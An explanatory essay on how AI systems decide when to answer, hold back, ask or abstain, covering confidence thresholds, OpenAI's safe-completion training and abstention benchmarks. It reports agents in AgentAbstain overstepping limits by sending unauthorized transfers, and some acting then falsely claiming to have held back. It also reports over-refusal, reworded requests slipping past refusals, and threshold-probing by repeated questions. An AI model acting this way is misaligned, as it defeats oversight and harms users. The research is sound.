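A lower threshold usually raises both coverage and risk. Suppose the assistant now answers 900 of 1,000 questions and gets 72 wrong, for a coverage of 90% and a risk of 8%. With a penalty of 100 for each error and 10 for each abstention, the total penalty rises from 6,000 to 8,200. Only 68% of the extra 100 answers were right, well below the 90% at which answering and abstaining carry the same expected penalty.

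Coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the error rate on those answers) are each easy to improve by making the other worse, so neither means much alone. An assistant that answers only the simplest question it gets all day may have no selective risk, but its coverage will be very low.

### A model that learns to defer from examples

Chandrasekaran's small decision model, which outputs YES, NO or TBD, learns when to defer from labeled examples. Most of the examples are pairs of sentences. The label is YES if one sentence supports the other, NO if it contradicts it, and TBD if it does neither. For instance, a report that a manager approved one project does not establish that the manager approved all of them, so the pair is labeled TBD.

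The runtime can then compare each output with a threshold and return TBD if no output reaches its threshold. Because the thresholds are outside the model, a bank could change them to make the system more cautious during a wave of fraud, without retraining the model. The bank would be able to see in the system's log when the policy changed.

When Chandrasekaran set aside the 10% of test cases with the lowest confidence, the model's average F1 score rose from 0.825 to 0.863. A threshold therefore still helps a model that has learned to defer.

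Chandrasekaran also reports that the score falls to 0.49 if the model can only output YES or NO. Most of this fall is built into the test, so it gives only limited support for the third output. TBD is the right answer in nearly a third of the cases, and a model that can't output TBD scores zero on that class. A fairer comparison would be with a separately trained two-way model with a threshold, which Chandrasekaran leaves for later work.

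The model acted or blocked in 2,872 (20%) of the 14,064 cases that called for deferral. Its average confidence when it wrongly output YES was 0.74, so a bank would need a fairly strict confidence threshold to catch most of these errors. In one case, the model treated "maybe something will open up for you" as support for a possible opening at a particular company.

The training data also limit what a YES can mean. The model only assesses whether a text supports a claim, so the runtime still has to check whether the bank permits the action and whether an analyst has to approve it.

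### An agent that relies on rules

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes QueryProof, an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing database queries. QueryProof leaves much less to its language model, which is small by current standards (7 billion parameters), and uses fixed rules for most decisions about how to respond.

The agent checks for forbidden requests, such as an instruction to change the data, and refuses them before it calls the model, so any hostile instructions hidden in them never reach the model. Next, the agent looks up the user's terms in the company's list of definitions. "Gross revenue" matches one definition, so the agent can go ahead. "Revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user means. It also asks for clarification when the company recognizes a term but has never defined it. The agent abstains if a term matches nothing in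 the data or if the question concerns a period the data don't cover.

The model writes a query only after that. The software runs the query with read-only access and checks the result for problems such as impossible values or a missing date filter. These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but on one set of trial questions, 8 of the 24 answers that passed were wrong.

Lee also tried letting the model choose between competing definitions. This avoided a few needless questions to the user but produced four times as many unjustified answers to ambiguous questions. The model tended to pick a definition when asked to, whether or not the user's words supported the choice.

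In the final test, the agent responded correctly to 43 of 80 questions. A larger model with 32 billion parameters, prompted directly, got 24 right. The two did equally well on ordinary questions, so the agent's advantage came from questions that needed something other than a straightforward answer. The agent abstained correctly on 7 of 16 unanswerable questions, and the larger model on none.

The agent gave 37 answers, and 13 were wrong, a selective risk of 35% compared with 75% for the larger model. All 13 wrong answers were to questions where the agent should have abstained or asked for clarification. It answered 24 of the 40 answerable questions and got every one right, so counting only answerable questions would give a selective risk of zero. Users can't tell which questions are answerable, so the 35% is the relevant figure for them.

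The comparison favors the agent because the larger model did not have the company's definitions. The 80 questions also came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the agent's lead was no longer statistically clear. Before the test, Lee removed phrases from the agent's vocabulary that could only have come from the test questions, but other design choices may still reflect the questions.

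The final test left two parts of the design largely untested. None of its ambiguous questions involved a term with two definitions, so it doesn't show how well the lookup for such terms works. Every system passed all eight hostile requests, so the test also doesn't show that refusing before the model call is safer. The argument for refusing first is that a model can't follow instructions it never receives, which seems sound as long as the rules detect the request.

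### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are right. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence are correct. Suppose the bank's assistant reports 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 5 for answering and 7 for escalating, so it answers, although the actual expected cost of answering is 15.

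*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The bank could do the same if its assistant were well calibrated on fees but overconfident about payment dates.

A model trained to estimate confidence can do worse than a simple hand-written score. Lee trained one to replace such a score, but on the 37 test answers its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.19 for the hand-written score. The model was trained only on answerable questions, so its training data included no answers that should have been clarifying questions. The bank's confidence model would have the same weakness if its training data left out questions that the assistant should not have answered.

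Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) suggests a way to detect the problem. If the probabilities are right, they also predict the error rate, so a batch of answers with an average confidence of 96% should contain about 4% errors. If the bank grades a sample and finds 10%, it should stop relying on the threshold until it has recalibrated the scores. It should check each kind of question separately, because overconfidence on one kind can cancel out underconfidence on another.

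### When nobody agrees on the costs

The rule also needs costs, which Chow took as given and Chandrasekaran leaves to whoever deploys the model. The bank may have to compensate a customer for a wrong answer, while the customer bears most of the cost when the assistant abstains. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore make the assistant too cautious.

Chow's alternative is to fix the share of cases that the machine may reject and then minimize errors, without specifying how bad an error or an abstention is. This suits a fraud team that can review only so many payments a day. But any threshold still implies how much worse an error is than an abstention. If the bank answers only above 99% confidence, it is treating an error as 100 times as bad as an abstention, and it should be able to justify that ratio.

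The disagreement may also matter less than it seems. If an abstention costs 10 and estimates of the cost of an error range from 50 to 200, the threshold lies between 0.80 and 0.95. The bank can count how many questions fall in that range. If there are few, it can just pick a value, but if there are many, it has a good reason to settle the disagreement.

### When the model or the users change

A confidence threshold fits the model and the questions that the developer used to set it. After an update, the new model may be right less often when it reports 95% confidence. Users' questions can also change, even if the software stays the same. If a new scam prompts many unfamiliar questions, for example, the assistant's confidence may be misleading more often.

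Lee used one set of 80 questions to choose an agent's confidence threshold and its rule for passing hard questions to a larger model. Together, the threshold and the rule raised the number of correct responses on that set from 58 to 59, but lowered it from 45 to 43 on the 80 test questions. Lee counts this as a failure.

The change looks better when judged by costs than by Lee's main score, in which a needless abstention and a wrong answer count as equally bad. On the test questions, its net effect was to replace four answers, two right and two wrong, with abstentions. If an error costs 100 and an abstention 10, this cut the cost of those four questions from 200 to 40. Four questions are too few to settle whether the threshold was good, but the case shows that a bank should judge a threshold by the costs it used to set it.

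The bank should therefore repeat the calibration check after every model update and whenever coverage shifts without an obvious reason. It should also keep measuring its reviewers' error rate. If a growing queue pushes the fraud team's error rate from 3% to 8%, the cheapest response to a doubtful question changes from escalation to abstention, even if the model and the customers stay the same.

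## Answering in part: restrained answers

A bank can write a rule that stops its assistant from revealing which amounts trigger a fraud check. A general-purpose chatbot gets questions about fireworks, viruses and locks, mostly from people with good reasons to ask. Nobody can write a rule for each question, so what the chatbot leaves out depends largely on how its developer trained it.

### Judging the reply instead of the user

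OpenAI used to train its models to judge a request and then either comply in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this went wrong in o3, an earlier model. They sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Someone planning harm could therefore get the details by wording the request neutrally, while an honest fireworks technician could be refused because of a poor choice of words.

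Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, instead judges the reply by whether it would make harm materially easier, regardless of who asked. Its main target is dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on committing a crime. Under the new one, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure that somebody could follow.

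If a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model writes example replies with the policy in its prompt, and another model filters out the unsafe ones. GPT-5 then learns from the examples without seeing the policy text, so it must learn to recall the policy on its own. The examples cover direct answers to harmless requests, general guidance without operational detail, and refusals that give a brief reason and suggest an alternative. In the second stage, GPT-5 writes its own replies and receives a reward for each.

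### How the reward works

OpenAI computes the reward in three steps:

1. A grading model compares the reply with the policy and gives it a safety score, s. A severe or definite violation scores 0, a fully compliant reply scores 1, and a minor or borderline violation falls in between.
2. Another grading model gives a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives or a clear reason for declining. The score is high if either kind of help is good.
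3. The reward is the product, r = h × s.

The customer's question about how the bank spots fraud shows how this works. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | s | h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, with the exact amounts | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal, with advice on protecting an account | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| General explanation, amounts withheld | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
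| General explanation, with a rough range for the amounts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores gives a seriously harmful reply zero, however useful it is. If OpenAI averaged them instead, the full explanation would get 0.50, almost as much as the flat refusal's 0.55. Multiplying also rewards the model for improving on a flat refusal, which refusal training did not do.

The last row shows a weakness in the method. Because the reward is a product, a gain in helpfulness can offset a small loss of safety, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the method as maximizing helpfulness within strict safety limits. Here, the rough range earns the highest reward if its safety score is above 0.78 (0.7/0.9). A bank that wanted a firm limit could give no reward to any reply below a minimum safety score. Alternatively, it could square s, which would cut the last reward to 0.58.

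Direct and indirect help share one score, so the reward also doesn't distinguish answering part of a question from declining it gracefully. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks request falls between the two. It apologizes, lists the specifications it won't give, points to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A technician might find that useful, but someone who wanted the specifications would call it a refusal.

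### What the comparison found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was meant to differ only in safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, data and general ability. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, and automated graders scored the replies.

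GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled pair gives better evidence about the training itself. In that pair, safe-completion training also made replies to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on harmless and malicious prompts stayed about the same. The model with this training did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although the researchers suggest that the extra failures were mostly minor.

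Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. The graders scored helpfulness only for safe replies, giving a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2, and a useful alternative 3. Much of the gain could therefore come from replacing "I can't help" with a refusal that includes safety advice or a useful alternative.

When the new models failed, their replies were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. We would expect this from a model that has learned to leave out operational detail even when it misjudges a request.

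The automated graders credit the same behavior that the training rewards, so a check by people matters. OpenAI had three to five outside reviewers compare replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without showing them its policy:

| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
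| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' judgments support the main result, since they rated safe completion much more helpful and no less safe. However, unlike ordinary users, they saw the two replies side by side, so they could often see what one had left out.

OpenAI still uses the method. Under its Model Spec, as copied on the Chinese developer site CSDN, models should follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the approach as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where that is safe.

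Partial answers are harder to control in voice assistants because an app can delete half an answer from the screen but can't take back words the user has already heard. According to OpenAI's system card for its GPT-Live-1 voice models, the runtime checks what the model generates during the conversation and can steer or interrupt a response that may be unsafe.

### What users think of partial answers

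In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different ways of holding back. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies. The questions were worded neutrally, such as a request for some classic jokes, and the researchers gave each participant a harmless or harmful motive for asking. For the joke request, the participant was either collecting jokes for a coffee-table book or planning to adapt them into something offensive.

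GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance:

- A direct refusal declined without a reason.
- An explained refusal gave the reason.
- A redirection declined to give specifics and offered related information.
- Partial compliance gave general information and no usable detail.
- Full compliance answered the question.

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction, transparency, frustration and willingness to use the system again. They liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was harmful, so user approval does not measure safety. Of the four ways to hold back, partial compliance did best. Compared with full compliance, it lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusal and redirection fell in between.

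In this study, though, partial compliance means a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and the researchers told GPT-4o not to mention any limits. That is closer to silent degradation than to a restrained answer. It still lost less than half as much on transparency as a direct refusal, even though only the refusal disclosed that the model was declining. Participants saw only one reply to each question and had no way to know what was missing, so their ratings measured how transparent a reply seemed.

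The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall. The best predictor of a rating was whether the reply matched what the participant expected. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about how a model refuses than about detecting intent. However, participants assigned a harmful motive reacted worse when the model held back than those assigned a harmless one, and they found partial compliance less appealing. The researchers acknowledge that detecting intent would still help a system decide whom to refuse. They also couldn't check whether participants stayed in character.

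A bigger limitation is that participants rated the replies without having to use them. A customer with a frozen account may give a pleasant, empty answer a good rating and still be unable to pay the rent. The study shows what people like to read, which matters for whether they keep using a system, but it doesn't show whether the replies helped them.

The researchers also tested how nine models respond by default, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The models used partial compliance less than the other ways of holding back. The GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, while Claude tended to redirect. All nine models predate GPT-5, so the results don't show how models behave after safe-completion training.

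Reward models, which score replies during training, may be part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o acting as a judge. All six often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of holding back, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was harmful. The researchers see this as a mismatch with what users want. But a low score is arguably correct for a vague reply that hides its vagueness, because raising the score to please users would train models to conceal omissions.

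### Restraint that depends on earlier conversations

The right answer to a question can depend on what came before it. Asking how long police take to reach a rural address is ordinary for someone choosing a house, but not for someone who has spent a week writing about revenge on a neighbor. Safe-completion training focused less on guessing intent from a single prompt. OpenAI has since begun to consider intent again, using longer stretches of conversation, which contain better evidence of it.

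OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that ChatGPT should ordinarily discuss violence with people who have factual, historical or preventive reasons to ask, but leave out operational instructions. In May, OpenAI described a way for ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. A separate model records these signs in short factual notes called safety summaries. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, such as suicide or violence.

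In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The company gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT hold back because of something the user never said.

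On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced further limits, to begin rolling out within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that this limit applies regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even if the detail is available elsewhere online.

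These limits have different triggers and fail in different ways. A limit on a topic is predictable. A historian of mass attacks will lose useful detail, but can learn the rule and go to an archive. A limit based on age depends on a prediction of the user's age, which an adult mistaken for a teenager can correct with proof. A limit based on warning signs is the hardest to challenge, because the user may not know that it applies. OpenAI has not defined the signs and says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably.

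False alarms will probably far outnumber real cases, because few people plan violence. If 100 of ten million users do, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 10,000 harmless people, including novelists, worried relatives and victims of threats. More than 99% of its flags would be wrong. This is a good reason for a mild first response, because a novelist who loses some detail about weapons can still write the book, whereas a mistaken account ban or police referral could do serious harm. The restraint only helps if it stays narrow, so it should not make ChatGPT vague when someone who has received threats asks how to get a restraining order.

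### Where partial answers fail

The most basic failure is that the reader mistakes a partial answer for a complete one. Suppose a customer gets a phone call from someone who claims to work for the bank, and asks the assistant how to tell whether the call is genuine. The assistant knows five signs of a fake call, but leaves one out because scammers could use it to improve their script. The call shows none of the other four signs, so the customer trusts the caller and reads out a security code. Every statement in the answer was true, but the customer came to harm because the list looked complete. The assistant should have said that no list can prove a call is genuine, and told the customer to hang up and dial the number on their card.

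A partial answer can also take the place of advice the user needs. Zheng and colleagues illustrate dangerous topics with someone who has accidentally shot themselves in the foot and asks how to remove the bullet and stitch the wound without going to the hospital. A vague reply about keeping wounds clean leaves out the dangerous procedure but could suggest that home treatment is enough. A good restrained answer would decline to describe the surgery but tell the user clearly and specifically what to do instead, which is to leave the bullet in, press on the wound and call an ambulance.

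This failure is hard to spot from ratings because vague advice reads well. A developer could instead ask test users what they would do after reading the reply, and count how many choose something dangerous or useless.

Answers that are harmless on their own can also add up to the information the system meant to withhold. A fraudster might ask the bank's assistant whether a $5,000 payment would trigger a check, then ask about $2,500 or $7,500 depending on the answer. If the threshold is below $10,000, ten yes-or-no answers will locate it to within $10, because each answer halves the range. No single answer reveals much, so a grader who looked at them one at a time might pass them all.

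Safe-completion training is vulnerable to this problem because the reward scores one reply at a time. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often start with a legitimate-sounding discussion and nudge the model toward specifics. GPT-5's fireworks reply also comes close to assembling the answer itself. It withholds the calculation but offers a circuit template without numbers, and tells the user to get the numbers from the manufacturer. That is the right help for a licensed technician, but the protection against anyone else depends on whether they can get the manufacturer's data.

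One remedy is for the runtime to record what it has withheld. If the bank's runtime stores "fraud thresholds: withheld" as a typed value, it can check later replies against that entry, even if the customer changes the subject and comes back. OpenAI's safety summaries serve a similar purpose across conversations, but so far they cover only self-harm and violence. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where pieces of technical information are especially likely to be harmful when combined. Neither approach stops a person who spreads the questions over several accounts or different companies' models.

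### How much to say about the gap

Telling users about an omission lets them look elsewhere and keeps them from relying on an incomplete answer. But if every reply ends with a list of what the model left out, people will stop reading the lists and miss the omissions that matter. A notice can also help someone who intends harm by naming the critical ingredient or step.

Notices about omitted information add a manageable amount of clutter if the system mentions only gaps in what the user asked for. Someone who asks why an attack happened has not asked how the attacker got the weapon, so an answer without that detail is complete and needs no notice. When there is a gap, a bank's assistant can usually mention it in one sentence, next to the information it affects.

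A notice can limit hints by describing what was withheld in the user's own terms. GPT-5's fireworks reply lists several withheld specifications, but the user had already named them, so the list reveals nothing new. If the user had asked only how to set off the charge, the same list would have told them what to look up. In that case, "I've left out the technical settings" would be enough.

The pattern of notices can reveal a secret even if their wording doesn't. If the bank's assistant says "no check" for small payments and declines to answer only for amounts above the threshold, the fraudster can find the threshold from the refusals. To prevent this, the assistant has to give the same reply for every amount, even when the true answer would be harmless.

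Users may prefer a reply that hides what it leaves out to one that admits it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, redirection, which said that it was withholding specifics, scored worse than partial compliance, which withheld them without saying so. But the two replies also differed in the information they gave, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the admission. A better test would give people the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying that something was left out, then have them act on it. Even if that sentence lowered ratings, it would be worth including if it stopped people from trusting an incomplete list of scam signs.

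Restraint based on earlier conversations needs more care, because the reason for holding back may be more sensitive than the information left out. Telling someone that their recent chats look violent could insult a novelist or warn someone planning an attack. The system can still say what it has left out without saying why, so the novelist knows the answer is incomplete and can look up the missing detail elsewhere.

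## Saying "I do not know" and asking for more

In a restrained answer, the system leaves out something it could have said. At other times it has nothing reliable to say, because a fact is missing or the question has no answer. It can then ask the user for more information or abstain. The right choice depends on what is missing and who has it.

### What makes a question unanswerable

For a large test of language models, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sorted unanswerable questions into six kinds. At the bank, they might look like this:

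| Kind | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | "What will the dollar be worth next June?" | Abstain, and say that nobody knows |
| False premise | "Why did you close my savings account?", when the account is open | Correct the mistake |
| Outdated information | "What is today's savings rate?", when the assistant has last month's | Look it up, or abstain and give the date of the old figure |
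| Personal judgment | "Is a nicer apartment worth the extra rent?" | Set out the considerations without a verdict |
| Missing detail | "How much interest will I pay on a $5,000 loan?" | Ask how long the loan is for |
| Unclear intent | "Cancel my card", from a customer with two cards | Ask which one |

A clarifying question makes sense if the user probably has the missing information and it would change the reply. In one AbstentionBench example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give after the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. The owner can weigh the dog, so the system should ask for the weight. If the user can't supply what is missing, a question only delays the abstention. When the user's question rests on a false premise, the system usually doesn't need to ask or abstain, because it has enough information to correct the premise.

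In a more ordinary case, the question has a settled answer but the model never learned it. The user can't help, so the system should look the answer up or abstain.

AbstentionBench counts clarifying questions, caveats and plain statements of ignorance as abstention. Its scores therefore show whether a model avoided a definite answer, but not whether it picked the most useful alternative.

### Why models guess

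In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such guesses to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only memorize them, and it can't reliably memorize what it has seen once or never. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier by counting a sentence as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when writing is then at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Without a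 pattern to learn, the classifier has to guess, so the model will write errors even if its training text contained none.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. Of the ten they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

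Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The guesser wins by 76 to 70, although it also makes 24 false statements.

The proposed remedy states a confidence threshold, t, in the test's instructions and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. The guesser's score falls to 76 − 72 = 4, while the cautious model still scores 70.

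This is Chow's rule applied to an exam, since compared with a right answer, an abstention loses one point and an error loses four. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should give the model the threshold. Otherwise, a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. They also want the penalties in the main tests that companies compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

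The scheme gives no credit for a good clarifying question, and its creators acknowledge that it doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on something the user left unsaid. Their argument shows that tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing is caused by the tests. AbstentionBench offers some support for a causal link. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the models worse at abstaining.

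### Reasoning models in 2025

AbstentionBench, first released in June 2025, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Most models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, and much worse on the other kinds. Model size hardly mattered. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they came from. Their most surprising result was that reasoning training had reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. Letting the models reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally even less likely to abstain. The models sometimes expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer.

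In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues studied that mismatch by giving five reasoning models math problems that lacked a key fact or had another fatal flaw. They told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. In the rest, the models either made up what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about buying an appliance, or reasoned in circles until they reached the length limit.

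The models often had the information they needed to abstain. When the researchers interrupted the circling models and demanded an answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point on more than half of the problems. Many could also explain the flaw when asked why a problem was unsolvable, but this is weaker evidence because the question reveals that the problem has no solution. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity gave stronger evidence. By the end of the reasoning, it could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models. The researchers then used the classifier to decide when to nudge a model toward abstaining. Abstention rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

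A runtime could use such a signal to stop an agent before it acts, but only if the model produces one. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, looked for a warning signal in three small models and found none in Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the third, Phi-3-mini, internal activity spiked 57 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model settled on a wrong answer. That would give a monitor one or two seconds of warning on an ordinary graphics card. But when the model chose its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, the detector found a spike in only 17 of 50 runs.

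This study is too small to show how common the problem is. Its main comparison rests on one arithmetic question, and Ruddell, who works at SnailSafe.ai, has published the prompts but not the formula for the signal. The answer counted as an error, 48, may also be correct. The question requires multiplying by the number of steps taken so far, and the prompt then redefines a step to include reading the question. By that definition 48 is right, so a model that shows no sign of conflict may just have followed its instructions.

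### Agents that should stop

An agent that guesses may take a wrong action, such as cancelling a flight, where a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is sound, and the other has a single change to the instructions, data or tools that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, a policy may be dated 2024 in the file's own record but 2025 in the official register.

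The changes cover eight situations. An agent can detect five of them before it starts: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting requirements, unusually high stakes, or a lack of suitable tools. The other three appear only during the work, when a tool fails, sources conflict or a new risk emerges.

An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and either refuses the flawed one or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. For tasks that change something, the researchers check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message.

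| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leaders are effectively tied, but a bank should prefer Claude Opus 4.7 for transfers, where a wrongful action does more harm than a needless stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with 53.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%, and GPT-4o was last with 33.0%. Models did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67% on average) and worst when sources conflicted (28%). They were no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

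Among the runs in which an agent should have held back, 60% ended correctly. In 18%, the agent withheld the action but never said so, which leaves the user waiting. In 20%, it went ahead. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have held back, which is the most dangerous result because the user has no reason to check.

In 74% of failures during the work, a tool had already given the agent the evidence that should have stopped it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing, then sent an unauthorized $500 anyway. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account prevented it. A runtime that requires a recorded verification before any transfer would block the $500 payments whatever the model wrote.

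The test ran each task once per model and included no current-generation models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Newer models won't necessarily do better. Across earlier generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

### Tests that penalize wrong answers

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual knowledge that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention counts as zero. All the questions have answers, so the test measures whether a model abstains when it lacks a fact, but not whether it notices a false premise.

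On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 out of 100, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. So when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

Two versions of Gemini 4 do much better on this last measure, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. They gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. The next best rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, so a low rate does not imply broad knowledge.

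Models have probably improved. On an older version of the test, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The figures aren't directly comparable, but the new version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The one-point penalty is mild. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, it corresponds to a 50% threshold, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. The same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 with the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold, and about −29 with the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, which might suit questions about bank fees. The model might abstain more if the instructions stated those penalties, but a bank should test this before relying on it.

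### How people react to doubt

People tend to read an unhedged answer as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants could rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Nearly 90% relied on answers that stressed certainty, and nearly as many relied on plain ones such as "The answer is (A)". When the AI hedged, about 90% looked up the answer. When the hedges matched the AI's accuracy, participants learned within about 20 rounds to use them almost perfectly. When the AI hedged too much, participants averaged 66% correct, but this rose to 98% once the hedges became accurate.

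AI advice also seems to make people less willing to say that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered questions with or without the option of consulting an AI, and could always decline to answer. The effect appeared even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. A confident error by an AI can therefore also remove the user's own doubt, which is a second safeguard.

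Yet people dislike abstentions. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 replies on a five-point scale. Participants recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate than the right ones, but were still more satisfied with the wrong answers than with "I am unable to answer". When two of the 18 replies were abstentions, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were abstentions, adding a reason made no clear difference. Training a model on satisfaction ratings may therefore teach it to guess, much as the usual tests do.

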